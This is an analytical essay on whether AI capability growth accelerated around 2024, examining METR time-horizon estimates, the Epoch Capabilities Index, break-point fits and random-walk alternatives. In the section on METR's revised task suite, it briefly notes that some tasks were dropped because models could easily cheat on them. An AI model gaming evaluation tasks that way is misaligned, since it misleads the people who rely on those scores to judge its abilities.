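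The gap between the old trend and METR's newer estimates grew in steps. The table extends the old trend forward from Claude Sonnet 3.7, using METR's more exact doubling time of 196 days, and compares it with METR's Time Horizon 1.1 estimates for four later models.

| Model | Released | Old trend (hours) | Measured horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) | Gap (log10 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
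| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.8 | 0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.2 to 3.4 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.0 to 8.0 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 2.8 to 12.2 | 0.31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 3.4 | 12 | 5.3 to 66 | 0.55 |

All four later models are above the old trend, which passes at or just below the bottom of each interval. Every gap in the table is measured from the same estimate for Sonnet 3.7, so the four gaps are not independent evidence of a faster trend. If Sonnet 3.7's true horizon was 1.8 hours, the top of its interval, the old-trend values become 2.1, 3.2, 4.6 and 6.0 hours, which all fall inside the intervals. A low estimate for Sonnet 3.7 could therefore explain much of the pattern. It would not fully explain the 27 hours of November 2026, when the old trend reaches only about 17 hours even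 with the higher starting point.

If the series follows a random walk, noise alone could have carried it away from its old trend. If we assume a new record every two months and noise of 0.1 log units per step, the accumulated noise between March 2025 and November 2026 is 0.1 × √10, or 0.32. The series gained 0.57 on the old trend over that period, which is 1.8 standard errors. Counting from May 2024 instead, the gain is 1.2 and the noise 0.39, which makes 3.1 standard errors. The earlier start gives a stronger case for a new growth rate, but May 2024 is a natural starting point only to someone who has already seen the graph. Christiano's simulations of US output showed how much choosing a date this way inflates significance.

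### How new tasks changed the slope

In moving to Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, mostly because descriptions were confusing, scoring had errors or models could easily cheat. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then retested 14 models. These are the doubling times before and after:

| Models in the fit | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
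|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

For models since 2023, a doubling time of 131 days instead of 165 means growth on the log scale is 26 per cent faster. The two estimates use slightly different sets of models, but the doubling time also falls when we compare only two models that METR measured on both the original and the new tasks. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the horizon rose from 5.4 minutes to 289 on the original tasks, doubling every 172 days, and from 3.5 minutes to 320 on the new tasks, doubling every 151 days. About four-fifths of that difference comes from the lower score for GPT-4, a model that was nearly three years old.

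The full-period figure stayed at 196 days partly because METR reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of retesting them. The estimates for the middle models fell and those for the latest models rose, which can leave the overall slope unchanged while making the trend curve upward more sharply. METR found that a single line fitted the data slightly less well than before.

METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. The new doubling time for models since 2023 is just inside the old 95 per cent interval, which ran from 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the interval describes how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same.

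METR changed its testing software at the same time. On the original tasks alone, the new software lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 minutes to 6.0 and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164, though METR attributes only a small share of the overall revision to the software change. In March 2026 METR also corrected a mistake in its curve fitting. Four of the five estimates in the table above predate that correction, which is another reason not to rely on any single gap.

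### One line or two

A LessWrong user tested METR's trend using only record-setting models, and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) favoured two joined segments over a single line. To check whether a few models were responsible for this result, the user removed a random 20 per cent of the points, refitted both versions, and repeated this a few thousand times. Two segments still looked clearly better.

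The break dates from these repeated fits were lopsided:

| Percentile of the estimates | Break date |
|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 |
| 25th | 2024.14 |
| 50th | 2024.31 |
| 75th | 2024.35 |
| 95th | 2024.36 |

Half the estimates fall after late April 2024, and nearly all of those are within three weeks of one another. The earlier half go back more than a year. The later cluster is probably due largely to GPT-4o, which came out on 13 May 2024, exactly where the estimates stop. Horizons climbed fast after that release.

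Removing points tests whether a result depends on one or two models, and here it mostly doesn't, but it can't rule out that the pattern in the whole record arose by chance. Each reduced set keeps 80 per cent of the points, so if a random walk happened to speed up in 2024, nearly every set will contain the faster stretch. The scores in each set also come from the same tasks.

The commenter who found the BIC arbitrary wanted to start from explicit odds instead, but the two methods give similar results. A BIC advantage of D corresponds roughly to a likelihood ratio of e^(D/2). Someone who starts at four to one against a bend reaches even odds when D is 2.8, and twenty to one in favour when D is 8.8. The more serious weakness is that nobody in the exchange included a random walk among the candidate models. Epoch AI has since run a similar analysis.

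### What might have changed in 2024

The discussion raised several possible causes of the speed-up, but its uncertain date makes it hard to choose among them. Training from human feedback seemed unlikely because OpenAI had already used it for InstructGPT in 2022. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out its working before it answers, fitted better, but o1-preview, the first model trained to do this, appeared in September 2024, months after the estimated bend. Several models without this training were also already on the faster line. The user who ran the test still leaned towards this explanation, and a later graph with separate lines for models with and without chain-of-thought reasoning seemed to support it.

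Other users thought reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check better explained the faster trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, was unusually good at software for a model that did not write out long reasoning, and some people suspected at the time that this kind of training was the reason. Laboratories had also begun to clean their data more carefully and include more software engineering in it. None of these changes has a precise date, because laboratories rarely disclose when they start using a method.

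How long the faster trend lasts depends on its cause. One argument on LessWrong is that reinforcement learning produced fast gains because laboratories used so little compute for it at first, and that growth will slow once it takes up a large share of their compute. The faster trend would then resemble the catch-up growth of language models before 2020, which ended when they reached the frontier. If the new methods instead keep improving at the same pace, the faster trend will last longer. The record up to November 2026 is consistent with both explanations.

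### Too few long tasks

The latest points matter most for detecting a change, but they are also the least precise. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, which led her to raise a forecast she had made in January. The 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is 3.6 doublings above the lower, which is nearly fifteen months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months and more than two years if it doubles every seven.

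To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Cotra counts 19 software engineering tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and never solved the other five. With so few tasks beyond the model's ability, it is far easier to rule out a horizon of 3 hours than one of 50. The upper bound is therefore 5.5 times the estimate, while the lower bound is less than half of it. Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

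The lengths of the long tasks are uncertain too. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the eight-hour group and used estimates for the other 26. The November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That eases the shortage of hard tasks, but the newest points were measured on a different task suite from the oldest.

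### Errors that every model shares

Noise in separate estimates tends to cancel out over several models, but an error in the tasks doesn't. If a scoring program wrongly rejects good solutions to a ten-hour task, every model strong enough to solve it scores too low, and if the task has a loophole, every model that uses it scores too high. Weak models fail the task in either case, so the error affects only the recent part of the trend, where it can look like a slowdown or an acceleration.

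The effect on the evidence can be large. Suppose that k models each have a measurement error with standard deviation s, and that the errors of any two have a correlation r. The variance of their average error is then

s²·(1 + (k − 1)·r)/k

METR's intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 imply that s, the standard error for a single model, is about 0.16 log units. If the errors of six models are independent, their average has a standard error of 0.065, so an average surplus of 0.15 is 2.3 standard errors from zero. If the correlation between errors, r, is instead 0.8 (an illustrative value), the standard error rises to 0.146 and the same surplus is 1.0 standard error from zero. The six models then provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones, but the usual forms of the CUSUM and the BIC would treat all six as independent.

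Shared errors don't always change the slope. If METR overstates every human time by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor, and the line on a log scale moves up but keeps the same slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested several errors of this kind. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between testers changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version.

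The slope does change if the error grows with task length. Suppose the measured horizon rises from 1 hour to 32 in twenty months, doubling every four months. If the one-hour tasks are measured correctly but the 32-hour tasks really take 16, the true horizon doubled every five months. If the long tasks really take 64 hours, it doubled every 3.3 months. ErnestScribbler suggests one plausible source of such an error, which could not be tested with the available data. METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, who would finish them faster than a typical tester. In that case, the true horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

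The seven-month trend could have held all along only if the 32-hour tasks really take about 7 hours and the one-hour tasks are timed correctly. This would mean the long tasks were overestimated more than fourfold relative to the short ones, which is a larger error than the typical difference between two testers. Such an error is unlikely to explain the whole change, though a smaller one could easily explain part of it.

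Nguyen and Fithian found a distortion in the middle of the scale. They estimated each task's difficulty for AI models from which models solved it, and compared this with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, so a model needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold jumps on the chart.

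A further check by Nguyen and Fithian largely rules out the flat stretch as the cause of the bend, although frontier models passed through this range in 2023 and 2024, around the bend's estimated date. They estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't convert difficulty back into human time, and after rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (an R² of 0.996). METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, which appears to have smoothed over the flat stretch in its curve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, but they see no reason for the relationship between difficulty and human time to stay regular beyond a day. Cotra notes that a month of software work can usually be split among several people working in parallel, so going from 80 hours to 160 may require less new ability than going from 1 hour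 to 2.

### Checkable tasks and other work

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the human times come from a small, unrepresentative group of people, and that the tasks involve no other agents, rarely penalize mistakes and require little judgment. These flaws affect every point on the graph, so they cast more doubt on what the horizons mean than on how fast they grow. They would affect the growth rate if models were improving faster at work that a program can score than at other work. There is reason to expect this, because reinforcement learning is easier to apply where answers can be checked.

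Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the benchmark with tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google gave to AI models. At OpenAI, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was around nine minutes. Horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implied, so the two measures differed in growth rate as well as level. However, this finding covers only four months at one company, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would keep the measured horizon lower.

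METR's own tests of judgment don't yet provide a comparable growth rate. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. But Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task within a year. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

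## The Epoch Capabilities Index and its break of April 2024

METR's time horizon comes from a single collection of tasks, most of them in software, so a flaw in the hardest tasks affects the estimate for every recent model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) spreads this risk over dozens of benchmarks in mathematics, science, coding and games. But putting these benchmarks on one scale requires a statistical model, and the size of any acceleration depends partly on that model.

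### One scale from many benchmarks

A single benchmark can track progress for only a short time. Weak models all score near zero on a hard one and strong models all score near 100 per cent on an easy one, so neither shows who is ahead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating the capability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that links them:

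expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, or ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty of 145.4 but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability score of 140 should get 39 per cent on WeirdML and 25 per cent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should get 59 per cent on WeirdML and 72 per cent on ARC-AGI. Going from 20 to 80 per cent takes about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and only 13 on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI separates models sharply but only within a narrow range.

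If model A has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and model B has scores on the same medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark connects them. Longer chains of this kind make it possible to compare models that never took the same test, and they connect the models of 2023 to those of 2026.

The scores don't determine the scale's unit or zero point, though. Doubling every C and D while halving every α leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and so does adding 50 to every C and D. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A growth rate of 15 points a year therefore means little by itself, but the ratio between two growth rates doesn't depend on which two values were chosen.

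The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so it doesn't build in steady growth. The formula does assume the same S-shaped curve for every benchmark. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Gregory doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks should all relate to general capability in the same way. If the shape of the curve changes gradually as benchmarks get harder, the scale stretches, and steady progress can look like an acceleration. To explain the whole break of April 2024, the stretch would have to be large enough that a point gained after the break represents only 0.54 times as much progress as a point gained before it. Gregory expects the acceleration to remain if a different curve is used, but doubts that the data alone could distinguish such a distortion from a real trend.

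The choice of benchmarks matters too. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, an independent rebuild on LessWrong, gets different values partly because it uses more benchmarks and drops eight that people find easy. (Anthropic's internal version, the AECI, also uses a different set.)

### The break analysis

To look for a change in the growth rate, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible break dates, leaving out the first and last tenth of the data. For each date, it fitted two straight segments that meet there, then chose the date with the smallest sum of squared residuals.

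The best-fitting date for the break in the Epoch Capabilities Index is 8 April 2024. The index grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85. A single line fitted to the same data rises by 10.9 points a year.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) was 47.0 for the two segments and 50.4 for the single line, which corresponds to a Bayes factor of 5.7 in favour of the break. Adding the break reduces the sum of squared residuals by about 42 per cent, well over the 28 per cent needed to offset the BIC's penalty for two extra parameters. But a Bayes factor of 5.7 is modest evidence. Someone who started at four to one against a break would end at about 1.4 to one in favour.

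Epoch AI also resampled its models at random, with replacement, and refitted the segments each time. The middle 90 per cent of the results covered these ranges:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break (points a year) | 6 | 11 |
| Growth after the break (points a year) | 13 | 18 |
| Ratio of the two | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 17 March 2023 | 19 August 2024 |

The two growth rates agree well with METR's. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 8.3 points a year means a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year means one every 3.9 months, close to METR's figures of seven and four months. The agreement would be more impressive if the two measurements were independent, but both series follow many of the same models. METR's time horizons have since become one of the benchmarks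 in the index.

Ho and colleagues had found the same break with an earlier version of the data. Growth on their scale rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year from April 2024, a ratio of 1.95. Their detector was set to report an acceleration only at a ratio above 2, so it did not report this one.

Ho and colleagues also tested the detector on artificial data. With moderate noise, it caught a doubling of the growth rate within two to three months. When the data contained no acceleration, it falsely reported one 38 per cent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 per cent of the time depending on the noise and the length of the record. These false alarms arose without any random walk, since the underlying trend in the data was a straight line. Even if the detector never missed a real acceleration, a false alarm rate of 38 per cent would mean that an alarm multiplied the odds of an acceleration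 by only about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend the detector for flagging possible accelerations that deserve a closer look.

### What the bend rests on

The 17 records are unevenly spread, with six before the break and eleven after it. The first four came within fourteen weeks, from DeepMind's Gopher in December 2021 to GPT-3.5 in March 2022. The next two, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, each came nearly a year after the previous record. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), no other model has led the index for nearly as long as GPT-4. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months.

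The early scores are also much less certain than the recent ones. GPT-3.5 scores 118.6, with an interval from 104 to 122, and Gopher scores 104.0, with an interval from 82 to 110. GPT-5 Pro's interval is less than five points wide. Yet the regression gives all the records equal weight. Repeating Epoch AI's fit shows that three models, Gopher, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, account for three-quarters of the sum of the squared residuals around the bent line.

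One of the scores near the break appears to have the wrong date. The table behind the analysis lists Gemini 1.5 Pro at 132.3 in May 2024, which made it a record by four points. A later table from Epoch AI splits the model into two versions and gives 127.2 for May and 132.7 for September. With those dates, neither version was a record, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet becomes one in June instead. Refitting the 17 points with this change slightly shifts the break, to early May, and the growth rates before and after it, to 8.2 and 16.3 points a year. But the Bayes factor in favor of a break doubles to about 12, which shows how much it can depend on one of the 17 points.

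As with METR's series, the most popular explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Epoch AI links the acceleration to reasoning models, which are trained for chain-of-thought reasoning, and to greater use of reinforcement learning. The first reasoning models came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the best break date and three weeks after the end of its 90 per cent interval. When Epoch AI ran the same method on METR's time horizons, it found a break in October 2024, with a 40 per cent speed-up.

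The method may explain the early date. Because the two segments have to meet, the fit can't represent a sudden jump. If scores jumped in late 2024, the closest fit would be a steeper line that starts some months earlier.

Epoch AI didn't test for a jump. A model with a constant growth rate and a single jump fits the 17 points in its table best when the jump is at the release of o1 in December 2024. The jump is 7.3 points, and growth is 8.8 points a year before and after it. This model's BIC is 47.9, compared with 47.0 for a bend (a change in growth rate) and 50.4 for a straight line. So at the end of 2025, the odds favoured a bend over a jump by only about 1.6 to one.

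### Records that depend on earlier records

These comparisons all assume that each record's distance from the trend line is independent of its neighbours'. That assumption is unlikely to hold in a frontier series, because developers build new models with the methods and data that produced the old ones. An advance in one model therefore usually carries over to its successors, as a shock does in a random walk.

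Keeping only record scores also makes the points in the series depend on one another. If a model scores too high by luck, its score stays in the series, and later models that are just as good are left out. OpenAI's March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 125.8, and its June version scores 121.9. The June version may have been weaker, or the March score may be a little too high. Either way, 125.8 remained the record for almost a year.

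The residuals from the single line come in runs. Five consecutive records, from Claude 3 Opus to o1-mini, lie below the line, and six of the last seven lie above it. Neighbouring residuals have a correlation of about 0.5. Either a change of slope or a random walk with constant drift would produce this pattern.

Resampling can't distinguish a real change in trend from accumulated shocks around a constant drift. Epoch AI drew 2,000 random samples from the 17 records, and the two-segment fit had the better BIC in about 80 per cent of them. But a sample of 17 drawn with replacement contains only about 11 different records on average, and the BIC counts the duplicates as new evidence. For the intervals in the table above, Epoch AI resampled all the models and rebuilt the frontier each time, which better reflects the uncertainty about which models set records. As with METR's trend, though, every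 sample comes from the one history in which scores rose faster after early 2024. A proper test would simulate histories with a constant drift and accumulating shocks, then search each one for its best break date, as Christiano did for US output.

A much simpler check is to treat the index as a random walk and look at its yearly steps. Whole years avoid giving extra weight to periods with many releases. The records at the end of each year were:

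| End of year | Record | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 109.0 | – |
| 2022 | 118.6 | 9.6 |
| 2023 | 125.8 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | 142.3 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 154.0 | 11.7 |

The average gain was 8.4 points in the first two years and 14.1 in the last two, a difference of 5.7. To judge whether that is large, compare it with how much the gains vary within each pair. The two gains in the first pair lie 1.2 points either side of their average, and those in the second pair 2.4. Adding up the squared deviations and dividing by two, the number of degrees of freedom left after estimating two averages, gives

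(2 × 1.2² + 2 × 2.4²) / 2 = 7.2

so a single year's gain has a standard deviation of 2.7. The difference between two averages of two years each happens to have the same standard error, 2.7. The observed difference is 2.1 standard errors from zero.

That isn't enough with so few data points. With two degrees of freedom, a random walk with constant drift would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about 17 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because whoever chose the dividing line between the pairs had already seen the graph. Splitting the record into half-years raises the probability to about 33 per cent, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both came out in the first half of a year, so the gains alternate between large and zero until 2024.

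The same scores favour a break by 5.7 to one if the residuals are independent, but are inconclusive if shocks accumulate. The second result is not evidence against a break, because the test would have missed nearly any plausible acceleration. With two degrees of freedom, a difference has to exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant at the 5 per cent level, so growth would have had to rise from 8.4 points a year to almost 20.

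The difference also depends heavily on one model. Most of the yearly records cancel out of the calculation, which leaves

difference = (record in 2025 − 2 × record in 2023 + record in 2021) / 2

GPT-4 held the record at the end of 2023, and its score affects the difference twice as much as either of the other scores. If its true score was 130, which is within its interval, the difference shrinks from 5.7 to 1.5. If it was 122, the same as the June version's, the difference grows to 9.5. The 2021 score has half as much effect but is even less certain.

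### The records of 2026

New data can test the April 2024 break in ways that reanalysing old data can't, provided the scale has stayed the same. Epoch AI recalculates every score whenever it adds models or benchmarks, so a model's ECI can change without anyone retesting the model. The index started with nearly 40 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, and Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* now lists 59.

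The scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026 are on nearly the same scale as the earlier ones. Both tables use the same two anchors. GPT-4 went from 125.8 to 126.2, o1 from 142.3 to 142.7 and Gemini 3 Pro from 154.0 to 153.1. Among former record-holders whose versions match, the largest change was 1.2 points. Scores for the weakest models rose more, by up to 11 points, but none of those models was ever near the frontier. The later table leaves out models from before 2023, but the old records for 2021 and 2022 are probably still usable, because models that scored between 109 and 118 in the old table mostly changed by about a point or less.

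The new records can therefore test the models fitted to data up to the end of 2025. The latest record in the September table is Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026. These are the scores that each model implies for that day:

| Model fitted to the 17 old records | Score for 9 June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Jump in December 2024, growth unchanged | 156.7 |
| Single line | 156.9 |
| Random walk with constant drift | 161.0 |
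| Bend in April 2024 | 162.9 |
| Actual record | 162.5 |

The bend's prediction was almost exactly right. The level shift, which had fitted nearly as well half a year earlier, predicted about six points too low, or eight months of growth at its own rate. This is stronger evidence against the level shift than anything in the original analysis, because nobody could have adjusted the fit to match. The random walk was only 1.5 points too low. It starts from the last record and uses the average growth since 2021, 12.7 points a year, so its predictions over half a year are almost the same as the bend's.

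Unlike Epoch AI's first analysis, its September estimate fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, and does not require the lines to meet. The record for reasoning models has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, while the record for other models rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other when the first reasoning models came out, so this estimate implies a level shift as well as a regime change.

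The ratio between the two growth rates is now about 2.2 instead of 1.85, but most of the increase comes from the slower line. That line starts at GPT-4, which lies three points above it, and a high first point makes the fitted slope flatter. The original analysis started fifteen months earlier and found growth of 8.3 points a year. The rate for recent models has changed much less, from 15.5 to 14 points a year, and all 13 record-setting reasoning models are within 2.2 points of that line, which is about two months of progress.

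Because 2026 was not over, the yearly calculation with the September scores runs from one September to the next. This gives four complete years, with gains of 7.6, 3.8, 20.0 and 12.5 points. Only the starting value, from 2022, comes from the old table. The table compares this calculation with the first one and with one that adds the latest record.

| Data | Earlier gains | Later gains | Difference | Standard error | p |
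|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old table, calendar years | 9.6, 7.2 | 16.5, 11.7 | 5.7 | 2.7 | 0.17 |
| September 2026 table, years to 1 September | 7.6, 3.8 | 20.0, 12.5 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 0.13 |
| Calendar years, with a record of 174 for 2026 | 9.6, 7.6 | 16.5, 12.4, 18.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 0.06 |

The difference nearly doubles in the September version, but the gains within each pair also vary more, so the evidence is hardly stronger. The yearly gains of 20.0 and 12.5 differ enough that a random-walk forecaster can still attribute much of the acceleration to one exceptional year, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

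The last row is the strongest, but it may mix two scales. The record reached 174 in November 2026. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's data, gives that figure and a score of 122 for GPT-4 in March 2023, four points below the score in both older tables. Globaia may have used the June version of GPT-4, which scored 122 all along, or Epoch AI may have revised the score. A revision is plausible because the index now uses a Bayesian model, whereas the September analysis used bootstrap samples, which Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* attributes to the previous method. The record of 174 is also 24 points above the higher of the two anchors, which is more than the distance between them, so a small change in how the scale is stretched could move it by several points.

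Taken at face value, a score of 174 is high even for the faster trend. Epoch AI's September trend line was at 168 in mid-November, with a 90 per cent band of 164.5 to 174.1 for the next record, so the new record was almost at the top of the band. The band was calculated as if each model's distance from the line were independent of the others', so it is too narrow if shocks accumulate. A forecaster who assumed a level shift would have expected about 160, and no plausible revision of the scale would close that 14-point gap.

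Rescoring the early models with the current method would show whether the last row of the table is sound. For now, the index excludes models released before 2023 because too few of them have enough benchmark scores. On the current scale, the slow period before the break is therefore little more than the year when GPT-4 had the highest score.

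## Eight curves, four measures and the choice of scale

Faster progress can take shapes other than a single bend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of AI ability and tested each curve by how well it predicted later models. For its 17-point break fit, Epoch AI's earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* had compared only two shapes, by how closely they matched models already in the data.

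Ho and colleagues had tried one forecast of this kind. They extended the trend in their scores from October 2024, and later models scored above it. They had deliberately chosen the least favourable starting date, when reasoning models arrived. Repeating the forecast from many dates makes the result depend less on any one of them.

### Measures and curves

One of the four measures is the ECI, which Epoch AI extended back to March 2022 by adding a score for GPT-3.5. Another is the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two with the ECI's method, but used answers to individual questions instead of scores on whole benchmarks. One combines several sets of mathematics problems, from school competitions to research level. The other uses only WeirdML V2, in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

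Here t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are constants that the fit chooses.

| Curve | Formula | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + b·t | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Differs between the groups, with a possible jump |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two joined lines | Changes once at most |
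| Log-augmented line | a + t·(b + c·ln t) | Rises, but ever more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + b·t + c·t² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b·(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a pace that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(c·t) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

METR's horizons are already in logarithms here, so a straight line means the hours grow exponentially, and the exponential curve means the doubling time keeps shrinking.

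### Predicting models the curve has not seen

The test uses an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and compared its predictions with the later data. It then added one observation, refitted the curves and repeated the comparison until the data ran out. Extra parameters help a curve in this test only if they improve its predictions.

Epoch AI chose in advance to rank the curves by their typical error (the root mean square) over the six months after each window closed. A longer horizon would separate the curves better, but the records are short. The windows also overlap, so one surprising model counts against a curve several times.

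The choice of models could also affect the ranking, so Epoch AI prepared each measure in four ways. The first used only record-setting models, and the second used the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values of the record. One held the record flat between releases, and the other drew a line from each record to the next, which prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same in all four.

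Epoch AI tested how stable each ranking was by dropping one observation at a time, or a block of a tenth of the data in the daily versions, and ranking the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 per cent of these trials joined the set of best performers. With 20 observations or fewer, a curve could join by beating the winner in a single trial. Epoch AI describes the set as an approximate guide to which curves are close to the best, not a formal test.

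### Three measures sped up

The ECI, the time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a straight line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split predicted best across the three. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models, so the split combines a level shift with a regime change.

On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on working under the benchmark's conditions, which allow five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But the index has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a break.

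On each measure alone, several other accelerating curves did about as well as the split, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Suppose an index grows by 8 points a year for two years and then by 15 points a year for two more. The best-fitting quadratic stays within 1.3 points of this bent line throughout the four years. Six months after they end, the quadratic is 2.8 points above the line, still no more than the uncertainty in a recent ECI score. Two years after they end, it is 14 points above the line and growing by almost 25 points a year, while the line still grows by 15.

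A six-month test therefore does little to distinguish one completed break from a slope that keeps rising. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, the record grew by 12.6 points a year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 15.0 points a year over the following six months. Over six months, the difference between those rates is only 1.2 points, which is weak evidence of a further acceleration.

### A random walk as the ninth candidate

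All eight candidates are fixed curves. Each treats a model's distance from the curve as noise that later models don't inherit, and none starts its forecast from the latest record. A random walk with drift would be easy to add. In each window, its forecast would start from the latest record and rise at the average rate so far, and its errors would be ranked alongside those of the eight curves.

A small version of this test is possible with the September scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and Claude Fable 5 each set a record when they came out, with four gaps of about six months between them. Each forecast below uses only the records from GPT-4 up to the model it starts from.

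| Forecast made at | Forecast for | Actual | Straight line | Random walk | Line through reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | 129.8 | 131.5 | – |
| o1, December 2024 | o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | 140.8 | 147.1 | 153.7 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 155.1 | 151.6 | 152.3 | 155.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.5 | 160.3 | 160.7 |

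The random walk beat the straight line every time, although it assumes a constant average growth rate. In December 2024 the straight line even predicted a score below the existing record. Beating a straight line on later data is therefore not enough to show that the slope changed, because a forecast can do that by starting from the latest record.

The line through reasoning models was the most accurate in the last two rows. Its December 2024 forecast was bad because the line was fitted to only two data points. Over the three rows with forecasts from both, the random walk had the smaller typical error (2.1 points against 3.7). Four forecasts are far too few to choose between them, and the scores come from a scale that Epoch AI recalculated later.

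All four of the random walk's forecasts were too low, so the drift may have risen. With constant drift, that would happen about one time in 16. Running all nine candidates on simulated random walks with constant drift would show how often the reasoning split ranks first by chance.

### Reasoning models as the cause

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to reasoning models but does not claim to have isolated the cause. Within a few months in 2024, developers began training models to write out their reasoning, using more reinforcement learning after pre-training, and using more computing power for each answer. The label "reasoning model" covers all three changes. In the September follow-up, the label also partly reflects release date, because Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 (February 2025) as a reasoning model.

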